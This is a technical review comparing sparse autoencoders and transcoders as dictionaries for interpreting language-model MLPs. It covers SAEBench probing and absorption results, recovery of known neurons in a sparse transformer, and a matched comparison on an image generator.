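Paulo and colleagues used SAEBench to run two tests, sparse probing and feature absorption, on their SAEs and transcoders. In both tests, researchers choose a concept in advance, such as positive sentiment or words that begin with L, and examine how the dictionary represents it. In automated interpretability scoring, they start from a latent instead and examine what it responds to.

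### Classifying texts with a few latents

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, and a sparse probe uses only a few latents. In the version that *AbsTopK* (2025) describes, researchers average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text and keep the latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without a given concept. They then fit a logistic regression to those latents on 4,000 texts and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new ones.

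*AdaptiveK* (2025) lists 35 yes/no tasks of this kind from five sources: short biographies (profession), Amazon reviews (product category and sentiment), European Parliament proceedings (language), GitHub code (programming language) and news stories (topic).

In an invented example, the task is to recognise positive reviews. A latent for words of praise has an average activation of 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.2 on negative ones, a difference of 0.7. A latent for refunds averages 0.1 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones, and a latent for kitchen equipment averages 0.6 on both. A probe limited to one latent uses the praise latent and learns a cut-off. If 41 of 50 new positive reviews are above the cut-off and 41 of 50 negative ones are below it, the accuracy is 82%. A probe allowed two latents would add the refund latent, which helps because it fires more on negative reviews.

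High accuracy from so few latents is meant to show that the dictionary represents a concept with individual latents rather than spreading it over hundreds.

### When "lion" replaces "starts with L"

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on an input because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there. A dictionary might have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the decoder vector of the "lion" latent also includes some of the "starts with L" direction, the general latent can stay inactive without making the output worse. A sparsity constraint encourages this because it leaves one fewer latent active.

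The resulting latent seems to mean "starts with L" but has unpredictable exceptions. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of "lion". Random test passages rarely expose such exceptions, so a detection score may not reflect them.

Ye and colleagues give the SAEBench formula for one word:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{specific}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{i \in \text{specific}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{i \in \text{general}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}.$$

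Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder vector scaled to length 1, and $p$ is the direction an ordinary probe finds for the letter. The score is the share of the letter information that comes from the specific latents.

Suppose the general L latent has $d \cdot p = 0.5$. On "lamp" it fires at 4 and contributes 2.0. No specific latent contributes, so absorption is 0%. On "lemon" the general latent fires at only 2 and contributes 1.0. A "lemon" latent with $d \cdot p = 0.2$ fires at 5 and also contributes 1.0, so absorption is 50%. On "lion" the general latent does not fire and the "lion" latent makes the entire contribution, so absorption is 100%.

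### SAEBench results by layer

Paulo and colleagues report the following scores for SAEs and skip transcoders. Higher probing scores and lower absorption scores are better. A dash marks a value the paper doesn't give.

| Model and layer | Probing, SAE (%) | Probing, skip transcoder (%) | Absorption, SAE (%) | Absorption, skip transcoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 10 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
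| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 76.1 | – | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 60.3 ± 16.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 2 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 33.5 ± 14.8 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 40.5 ± 17.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 31.3 ± 25.7 |
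| Pythia-160M, 8 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | 42.3 ± 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 27.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | 36.0 ± 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | 75.1 ± 10.3 |
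| Llama 3.2 1B, 10 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | 52.3 ± 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 12 | – | 74.6 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | 45.4 ± 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 14 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 19.9 |

In sparse probing, the skip transcoder scores higher than the SAE at 9 of 16 layers. It leads at five of six layers on Pythia, with an average advantage of 2.9 percentage points across all six, and at four of seven on Llama. On Gemma, the SAE leads at all three layers that have values for both, by an average of 2.9 points. The plain transcoder beats the SAE at three Pythia layers and loses at the other three.

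The SAE has lower absorption than the skip transcoder at 11 of 18 layers and higher absorption at the other seven. Averaged over layers, the two are nearly equal on Gemma (30% for the SAE and 31% for the skip transcoder) and on Llama (45% and 46%). On Pythia, the SAE does better, with 32% against the skip transcoder's 41%, and the plain transcoder does worst, with 49%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by layer. On Gemma, the skip transcoder is 8 points better than the SAE at layer 14 and 27 points worse at layer 18. The paper doesn't define its ± ranges. If they are standard errors, the 27-point gap has a standard error of about 31 points and is little evidence of a real difference. If they show the spread across the 26 letters, the averages are more precise than the ranges suggest, but the direction of the difference still changes between layers for no evident reason.

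In the introduction, Paulo and colleagues list "improved quality" in both absorption and probing among the paper's contributions. In the results section, they describe probing as similar, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers, and absorption as similar but noisy. The table better supports the results section's description, though the later-layer advantage in probing appears only on Pythia and at the last Llama layer. Paulo and colleagues add that they did not expect transcoders to reduce absorption, since changing the training target does not stop a specific latent from activating in place of a general one.

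### What each training target preserves

Sparse probing favors SAEs over transcoders because an SAE has to keep information that a transcoder can ignore. Suppose the residual stream already encodes that a text is in French, and a particular MLP does not use that information. A good transcoder for this MLP does not need a latent for French, so it may score poorly when probed for language even though it represents the MLP's computation accurately.

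Paulo and colleagues find it surprising that transcoders compete with SAEs at compressing the residual stream, but their SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, so neither dictionary was trained to do this. The transcoder does take the residual stream as input, which includes the outputs of all earlier layers, while the SAE's input is only the output of one MLP. This favours the transcoder in probing, although the training target favours the SAE. Which effect is larger could easily vary between layers and models, as the results do.

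Probing accuracy is only weakly related to reconstruction. The Gemma SAEs that lead in probing explain about a fifth of the variance in their target, so better-trained SAEs might lead by more. The skip connection does not appear to take useful information away from the latents, since the skip transcoder outperforms the plain transcoder at five of six Pythia layers.

Absorption is even harder to compare. The formula multiplies decoder vectors by a probe direction, and in an SAE both lie in the same activation space. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its score may depend on which of the two the probe was trained on. Paulo and colleagues don't say which they used.

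### Another comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Ye and colleagues ran SAEBench on two layer 13 dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*, an MLP-output SAE and a plain transcoder. The two scored almost the same in probing, 85.4% for the transcoder and 84.6% for the SAE. Absorption was 2.5% for the transcoder and 8.7% for the SAE, but the error ranges are wide enough to cover the difference. Both absorption rates are far below those of Paulo and colleagues at layer 14, perhaps because the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries have an eighth as many latents and allow about three times as many to be active.

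A dictionary can have low absorption simply because it has no specific latents that could absorb a more general feature, so low absorption alone is not evidence of good latents. The MLP's own neurons scored 0.0%, and neurons with random weights scored 0.7%.

The same evaluation is relevant to the earlier question of whether poor SAE training explains the transcoder's higher interpretability scores on Gemma. With these dictionaries, the automated interpretability score was 79.0% for the transcoder and 78.2% for the SAE, a smaller gap than the 4 points that Paulo and colleagues found. But the two studies' scores aren't on the same scale. Only 2 of the 14 test texts for each latent activate it here, so a scorer that rejected every text would get 86%.

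One of the researchers also read the top ten texts for 50 latents from each dictionary, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from, and found a pattern in 27 transcoder latents and 15 SAE latents. Of these, 16 from the transcoder and 6 from the SAE responded to something superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The blind test on Pythia-410M found more single-token latents in the SAE, but that SAE was trained on the MLP's input.

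Ye and colleagues also used the RAVEL test, which swaps latent activations between cities, to see whether editing latents changed the model's answers. The edit changed the intended fact 1.0% of the time with the transcoder and 0.2% with the SAE. Other facts stayed the same 94.0% and 98.5% of the time, respectively, but an edit that does nothing would leave them all unchanged. These success rates are too low to establish which dictionary is better for editing.

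Another test uses a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Researchers switch off the 20 latents most responsible for the cue and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. The SAE scored 0.17 and the transcoder 0.10. Ye and colleagues advise caution because scores range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many latents are switched off.

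### Accurate probes without the concept

Even a clearly higher probing score would be weak evidence of better latents. Korznikov and colleagues probed their partly random SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, using one latent per task. With about 225 active latents per token, the normal SAE scored 70% and an SAE with random, fixed encoder directions scored 65%, while guessing would give 50%. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Probing depends only on the encoder, so the SAE with the random encoder is the relevant baseline. The 5-point gap between it and the normal SAE is not much larger than the typical gaps between SAEs and skip transcoders.

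Probing and interpretability scores can also rank units in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents on 113 classification tasks. They measured AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single neuron averaged 0.872 and the best skip transcoder latent averaged 0.802. The neurons won 87 tasks and lost 8. On average, neurons matched or beat the learned dictionaries for every model tested, although neurons are harder to interpret across their full range of activation.

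The exceptions were mostly tasks about two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 such phrases, including "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, half the samples contain it, and the other half contain either the second word without the first or the first word followed by something else. The probes used the first six layers.

Judged by AUC alone, neurons appear to detect phrases fairly well. The paper reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, but its detailed results for Gemma 3 4B show that this takes about eight neurons per probe. Single neurons average 0.854 to 0.891 depending on the layer, compared with 0.964 to 0.988 for single transcoder latents.

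Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single unit for each phrase and looked at the passage of ordinary web text that activated it most strongly. That passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder, but in almost none for neurons.

A neuron can do perfectly on a test for a phrase even when its top passages don't include that phrase. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 9 on football scores, 2 on "social security" and 1 on "national security". The test for "social security" contains no football passages, so the neuron would perfectly separate the phrase from similar ones like "national security". Its top passages would still all be about football, so someone reading them would not learn that it responds to "social security".

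A high AUC can be just as misleading for transcoder latents. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs, but the top passage contained the phrase for 21.7% of the chosen latents in one and 2.6% in the other. The transcoder with the higher percentage was trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary could predict the MLP's output on their own.

Checking only one top passage is also crude. A latent for pensions in general might fire on "social security" but have "state pension" in its top passage, and it would count as a miss. The phrase test also didn't include SAEs. Applying the same check to the latents that SAEBench's probes select from SAEs and transcoders would show whether either kind of dictionary has latents for sentiment or language, or only latents that correlate with them.

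## Recovering known units in a sparse transformer

Interpretability scores, probes and absorption tests are indirect tests, because nobody knows which units a language model uses. A latent that looks clear could be a by-product of how the dictionary was trained. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model whose units they knew from the start, then checked whether an SAE and a transcoder could recover them.

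### A language model with eight active neurons per MLP

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its training text is TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and applies TopK to them with $k = 8$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the key of neuron $i$, the input pattern it responds to. Column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's value, the vector it adds to the residual stream. The MLP's output on any token is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known vectors with known weights, which is the kind of decomposition that SAEs and transcoders are meant to find.

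The team trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and chose this one because it was the sparsest with few dead neurons (3.5%). According to a formula they fitted to all 35 models, an MLP with 8 active neurons has to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss.

Recovering these units is informative about interpretability mainly if the units themselves are readable, so the team ran a detection test on 100 random neurons, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. Average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model with about the same loss, 1,024 neurons per MLP and no TopK scored 0.605. An ordinary model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so width explains only a small part of the difference.

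Even the sparse transformer's neurons don't all keep one meaning across their whole activation range. One neuron in layer 2 fires on the word "lesson" when a character has just learned one, and at a tenth of its peak activation it still fires in moral endings such as "learned that it 's important to share". A neuron in layer 3 is less consistent. It fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise ("she saw something very surprising:"), but its weak activations include sentences about a foolish decision and a tired prince.

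The neurons' effects on the output are also fairly easy to trace. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 98% to "eat". Setting all but 11 MLP neurons to zero preserved about 95% of that probability, and switching off only those 11 cut it to about a fifth. For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

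### The contest at layer 2

The team trained an MLP-output SAE and a plain transcoder on layer 2, the middle of the five layers. Both had 8,192 latents and $k = 8$, matching the true numbers, and used the same training settings, so they differed only in their input vector.

To measure recovery, the team used mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true vector $u_i$, MMCS takes the similarity of the closest learned vector $r_j$, then averages over all $N$ true vectors:

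$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

Suppose two neurons write the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has learned the decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The first neuron's similarities to the decoder vectors are 0.8 and −1, and the second neuron's are 0.6 and 0. The best matches are therefore 0.8 and 0.6, and the MMCS is their mean, 0.7. A single latent that blends the two neurons is the best match for both, and the useless second latent does not lower the score.

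The transcoder's decoder scored 0.709 against the true value vectors, and the SAE's decoder scored 0.465. The transcoder also reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

Neither dictionary recovered the units fully. In 256 dimensions, the best of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24 to any given vector. The SAE is about 30% of the way from this chance level to perfect recovery, and the transcoder is about 60% of the way.

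The transcoder's encoder had an MMCS of 0.564 with the true keys. The SAE has no equivalent score because its encoder does not operate in the space where the keys lie; its MMCS with the values was 0.410. Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, but MMCS compares only weights. Correlating each latent's activations with each neuron's over many tokens would directly compare how well the two dictionaries match the neurons' firing.

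The transcoder has an error of only 1%, even though its average similarity is 0.709. A vector with that similarity to its target misses about half of the target's squared length even when scaled optimally, since $1 - 0.709^2 \approx 0.50$. The most likely explanation is that the transcoder recovers the most active neurons well and the rare ones badly. The most active neurons dominate the error, while MMCS weights every neuron equally, apparently including the dead ones. Weighting MMCS by firing frequency would probably raise both dictionaries' scores and could change the gap between them.

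The team repeated the comparison with other values of $k$ and two other training methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, using three random seeds for each setting. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. Matryoshka trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reproduce the output on their own.

| Setting | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | MMCS with values, SAE | MMCS with values, transcoder |
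|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder does better on both measures in every row. The similarities barely vary between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.0002 or less, so luck in training the dictionaries can't explain the gap. But every dictionary was trained on the same layer of the same language model, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between models.

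### Which dictionary has the harder task?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina find the result surprising because they think the transcoder has the harder task. The SAE receives its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it. The transcoder doesn't receive the target, so it has to learn both which input patterns activate the neurons and what those neurons write.

They add that the sparse transformer meets the SAE's assumptions exactly. Each output is a sum of 8 vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which the SAE's decoder could represent perfectly. They conclude that the transcoder does better because its objective is better. An SAE can reach a low error with vectors that are useful for reconstruction but have little to do with how the MLP works, whereas a transcoder has to imitate what the MLP does.

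However, the sparse transformer meets the transcoder's assumptions even more closely. A transcoder with $k = 8$ has the same form as the MLP it imitates. If training set its encoder to $V_{\text{in}}$, its decoder to $V_{\text{out}}$ and its biases to zero, the transcoder would activate the same 8 neurons as the MLP on practically every token and have almost no error.

The SAE has no such guarantee. Its decoder can be exactly right, but its encoder must identify which 8 of 8,192 neurons were active from their summed 256-dimensional output, using only one linear step followed by TopK.

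A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the value vectors have length 1 and random directions, and the SAE has learned all of them correctly and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder. If neuron $i$ fires with strength $a_i$, the score of latent $j$ before TopK is

$$v_j \cdot y = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other active neurons. The dot product of two random directions in 256 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$. With 8 neurons active at strength 1, the score of an inactive latent is therefore noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \times 0.0625 \approx 0.18$. That is small for any one latent, but the largest score among the 8,184 inactive latents will be around 0.65.

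The true signals average 1 and also contain noise, so the weakest of the eight will typically be about 0.77. The selected latents would usually all be the right ones, though perhaps one token in six would include a false one.

This narrow margin disappears if the neurons fire at different strengths. If seven neurons fire at 1 and the eighth at 0.5, about a dozen inactive latents would outscore the eighth neuron. Missing that neuron would leave only about 3% of the output's squared length unexplained, so an SAE could often choose a wrong latent and still have a low error.

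Real value vectors are not random, and neurons with related meanings may write similar ones, which would make interference worse. But a trained encoder doesn't have to use the same vectors as the decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that each unit's encoder vector only has to be nearly orthogonal to the other units' decoder vectors, so the decoder vectors can be quite similar to one another.

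There are limits to what a better encoder of this kind can do, though. To read $k$ active units out of $m$, a slower nonlinear method needs a number of dimensions on the order of $k \log(m/k)$, while Garg and colleagues prove that linear read-out needs at least something on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

With $k = 8$ and $m = 8{,}192$, these come to about 55 and 213 before constant factors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found a constant of about 2 in experiments with a nonlinear solver that is given the true directions, which raises the first figure to 111 dimensions. The sparse transformer's 256 dimensions should therefore be enough for such a solver, but they may not be enough for linear read-out, where the constant depends on how much error is acceptable. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinear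 function to each linear read-out helps little, although TopK is a somewhat different case because whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other latents.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a related result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE's one-step encoder can't correctly recover every sparse combination of units, even when a slower method could. This is because all of the latents' scores are linear functions of the same few numbers. A transcoder's encoder has the same restriction, but it doesn't hurt recovery here because the sparse transformer's own MLP selects its neurons in the same way.

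The SAE's input is also its target, which makes it easy to copy the 256 numbers but not to identify the 8 neurons that produced them. It is therefore misleading to say that the SAE has the easier task for that reason. The team's argument is still partly right, because the transcoder has an exact solution that isn't necessarily easy to find. The transcoder's similarity of 0.564 with the true keys shows that training ended well short of that solution.

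### Encoder or dictionary?

The interference calculation assumes that the SAE has learned the right vectors, and the MMCS of 0.465 shows that it has not. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these two problems using artificial data with known units. They kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with a solver that searches for the best sparse code for each input. Recovery hardly improved, because most of the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

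With 5,000 true units and 10 active at a time, only about 3% of the latents a TopK SAE activated were correct. A classical method that learns the dictionary without a one-step encoder also failed at this size. Learning thousands of directions from sums of a few of them is evidently hard in itself. However, these dictionaries had only 5,000 training examples, so each unit was active in 10 of them on average.

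Korznikov and colleagues found something similar on artificial data in their earlier work on random baselines. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

These results support the team's claim that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong vectors. They also suggest that the transcoder may do better because it receives the MLP's input, which directly determines which neurons fire. This helps it separate the neurons' contributions, while an SAE receives only their sum. The transcoder could therefore have an advantage even if imitation is not a better goal.

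Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina argue that having the same form as the MLP doesn't explain the transcoder's advantage. In four of the five settings in the table ($k = 4$, $k = 16$, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training), the transcoder doesn't have exactly the same form, because it can't copy the MLP's rule for choosing neurons. Its MMCS with the value vectors is still at least 1.5 times the SAE's in these settings.

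This shows that the advantage doesn't depend on being able to copy the MLP exactly, but the transcoder variants still closely resemble the MLP. Each one scores its latents with a single linear step on the MLP's input and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A transcoder with $k = 4$ could still learn the right keys and values and keep the four strongest neurons, while every SAE variant has to identify the neurons from their summed output.

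Doubling $k$ to 16 raises the SAE's MMCS only from 0.464 to 0.469. If the SAE failed mainly because false latents narrowly outscore true ones, doubling $k$ should have helped more by making room for both. The small gain fits better with the finding by Barin-Pacela and colleagues that the learned dictionary is the main problem, though errors in choosing latents during training could be what prevents the SAE from learning a better one.

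A direct test would fix the SAE's decoder to the true value vectors and train only the encoder. If the error stayed well above zero, one linear step would be too little to identify the neurons, but if it fell close to zero, the difficulty would be in learning the decoder. Giving the SAE a more powerful encoder would also help to separate these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on GPT-2's residual stream by adding a hidden layer to the encoder. The resulting latents had a median interpretability score (F1) of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. The one-step encoder may therefore lower SAEs' interpretability scores in ordinary models too.

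### From children's stories to ordinary models

The sparse transformer is tiny, and its text is simple. Its neurons respond mostly to wording, characters' states and the conventions of children's stories, and the team says abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model this size. The dictionaries also had the correct number of latents, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

A more serious limitation is that the MLP is built like a transcoder. Ordinary MLPs have no TopK step, so their outputs aren't sums of a fixed, small number of neurons.

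If an ordinary MLP is a compressed version of a much wider sparse one, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, a transcoder may have the right form after all. The team tested whether such compression is possible by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. The error was 0.078, and each dense neuron typically mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts with another that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. So a dense MLP can approximate a wide sparse one, but the experiment doesn't show that the MLPs of ordinary models work this way.

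Results from ordinary models give some reason to doubt that their MLPs suit transcoders as well as the sparse transformer does. If they did, we would expect transcoders to reconstruct them better than SAEs do. But plain transcoders don't have the large advantage in accuracy on ordinary models that they have on the sparse transformer, and on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M they were less accurate than MLP-output SAEs.

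A transcoder also scores better on this test if it copies neurons, because in this model the neurons are the units to be found. In an ordinary model most neurons are polysemantic, so a latent that copies one may be no easier to understand than the neuron itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many transcoder latents in ordinary models closely match single neurons.

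## Training target or reading position

In *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder that beat the SAE had the same training target but read a different vector. The automated scores on Pythia, Llama and Gemma involve the same difference, since every SAE there was trained on MLP outputs. The transcoders' lead could therefore come from reading the MLP's input, which an SAE can also do. Paulo and colleagues imply that it comes from the training objective when they criticise SAEs for compressing activations instead of modelling what a component does.

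### What changes in each comparison

A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it reads. A transcoder therefore shares its target with an MLP-output SAE and its reading position with an MLP-input SAE, but it differs from both in being trained to predict rather than reconstruct. If its latents are more interpretable than those of an MLP-output SAE, the MLP's input may be a better place to read from, or training to predict may produce better latents. A comparison with an MLP-input SAE holds the reading position fixed, so it can't show how much the position contributes.

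Scoring all three dictionaries in the same way would separate the explanations. If $S$ is a dictionary's average interpretability score, the transcoder's lead over the MLP-output SAE splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{transcoder}} - S_{\text{output SAE}} = (S_{\text{transcoder}} - S_{\text{input SAE}}) + (S_{\text{input SAE}} - S_{\text{output SAE}}).$$

The first bracketed term is the effect of changing the training target while the dictionary still reads the MLP's input. The second is the effect of moving an SAE from the MLP's output to its input.

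On Pythia-410M, the skip transcoder scores 89.5% on fuzzing and the SAE scores 78.4%, a gap of 11.1 points. Splitting this gap between reading position and training target requires the score of an SAE trained on the MLP input, which nobody appears to have published. If that SAE scored 88%, moving the SAE to the MLP input would account for 9.6 points and changing the training target for 1.5. If it scored 80%, the split would be 1.6 and 9.5.

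The blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues estimates the effect of the target on the same model, but it measures that effect as a difference in the share of latents that a person found interpretable. The share was 6 percentage points higher for the transcoder, with an interval from about −10 to 22, which is compatible with either split.

### Two neurons that write the same direction

Reading position alone could produce a gap. Suppose one neuron fires in text about money ("she paid the cheque into the") and another in text about rivers ("they fished from the"). Both write the same vector $d$, which makes "bank" more likely as the next word.

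Let $p$ be the direction in the MLP's input that represents money, $q$ the direction for rivers, and $r$ a direction for the past tense, which this MLP ignores. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The MLP computes

$$x = a\,p + b\,q + c\,r, \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b)\big)\,d.$$

The input might be $4p + 3r$ on a token in a past-tense passage about money and $4q$ on a token in a present-tense passage about rivers. The output is $4d$ both times.

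An MLP-output SAE receives $4d$ in both cases, so no encoder could respond differently to the two tokens. The SAE learns one latent with decoder $d$, and some of that latent's top-activating passages are about cheques while others are about fishing. In a real MLP, other active neurons would make the two outputs differ. But the SAE could represent those differences with separate latents, and it would probably still keep a single latent for $d$, because splitting it wouldn't reduce the error.

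A transcoder can learn two latents with the same decoder $d$, one with encoder $p$ and one with encoder $q$. A single latent with encoder $p + q$ would also give $4d$ on both tokens, and would free a latent for something else. But the merged latent is inaccurate on an input such as $4p - 3q$. The river neuron is inactive there, so the MLP's output is still $4d$, but the merged latent's activation is only $4 - 3 = 1$. Two separate latents get this right because each sets its own negative values to zero. Training therefore favors separate latents only where the MLP's nonlinearity makes merging inaccurate, and even then the transcoder may merge them if it has few latents to spare.

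An MLP-input SAE has to reconstruct $x$, so it learns latents for money, rivers, and the past tense. The past-tense latent would look as clear to a reader as the other two, even though this MLP doesn't use it.

Someone who judged these latents by when they fire would probably accept both of the transcoder's and all three of the MLP-input SAE's, but reject the MLP-output SAE's only latent. Raters and scorer models look for patterns in text, and the MLP's input carries the context that distinguishes kinds of text. The MLP's output keeps that context only if it affects what the MLP writes. Detection and fuzzing scores would therefore be higher for the two dictionaries that read the input, even if training to predict the MLP's output did nothing for interpretability. The scores also wouldn't reflect that the transcoder leaves out the past tense and connects each context to its effect on "bank".

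### When one merged latent is better

Merging contexts is sometimes desirable. Suppose twelve neurons each fire on the word for Monday in a different language, and all write the same vector. An MLP-output SAE could represent this with one latent for Monday in any language, while a transcoder might have twelve latents, each for one word. All thirteen latents would be easy to describe, so an average interpretability score would not reflect the SAE latent's greater generality.

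Even the mixed "bank" latent has an effect that is simple to describe. If the test passages include the next word, an explainer model might detect that the latent fires just before "bank", and the latent could then score well.

We don't know how often real MLPs resemble each example. One could search a trained transcoder for pairs of latents with nearly identical decoder vectors but different encoder vectors, then check whether their contexts are related. If most pairs resembled the money and river latents, MLP-output SAEs would be mixing contexts that a reader needs to keep apart, whereas if most resembled the words for Monday, transcoders would be splitting concepts into narrower pieces.

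The public models from *Sparse Transformer* allow another test. An MLP-input SAE trained on layer 2 would have encoder and decoder vectors in the same space as the neurons' keys, so its similarity to the keys could be compared with the transcoder's 0.564. A similar value would suggest that reading the MLP's input is enough to find what the neurons respond to. A much lower value would suggest that the training target explains the transcoder's higher similarity.

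### A matched comparison on an image generator

The comparison on FLUX.1[schnell] matches the training of transcoders and SAEs most closely, and it found transcoders about as accurate as SAEs or modestly better. Mazur and colleagues describe the objective as the only difference between their dictionaries. Since both kinds have to produce the MLP's output, they differ in the vector they take as input.

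The three chosen blocks, 6, 12 and 18, are early, middle and late among the 19 that process image and text in separate streams. The model generates a picture in four denoising steps, so every dictionary also receives the current step as an input.

One image transcoder for block 6 left 28% of the output's variance unexplained, with an average of 138 of its 49,152 latents active. Reading the input instead of the output evidently reduces accuracy only slightly here.

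Identical training settings may not suit both kinds of dictionary equally well. The shared recipe starts each encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which suits SAEs better than transcoders. However, the team tested supplying the denoising step on transcoders, where it greatly reduced error or the number of active latents in the text stream. Most of the text-stream training data comes from padding, which extends every prompt to 512 tokens, so the three text comparisons may partly reflect how well the dictionaries represent padding.

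Mazur and colleagues describe transcoder latents from the same three blocks, including some for cat eyes, hands gripping objects and reflections in water, but they didn't score interpretability. They showed no SAE latents and only 256 latents per transcoder, chosen by a formula that favors sharp peaks in activation. Even with this selection, most of the displayed text latents in block 18 responded to control tokens, such as the end-of-sequence marker, instead of words.

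They also tested how editing transcoder latents changes the picture. Multiplying the activations of a group of cat latents by −60 removed the cat from 32 of 36 pictures. Editing several latents this strongly is a less demanding test than the faithfulness scores for single latents in language models. They compared several rules for choosing which latents to edit, but applied them only to transcoders, even though some would also work for an SAE. The experiments therefore show that transcoder latents can control an image, but not that they do so better than SAE latents.

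### Vision, protein and single-cell models

A brief search found no study, in language or any other domain, that scores MLP-input SAEs, residual-stream SAEs, MLP-output SAEs and transcoders on the same model. Several projects outside language have trained transcoders, and some of them have also trained SAEs.

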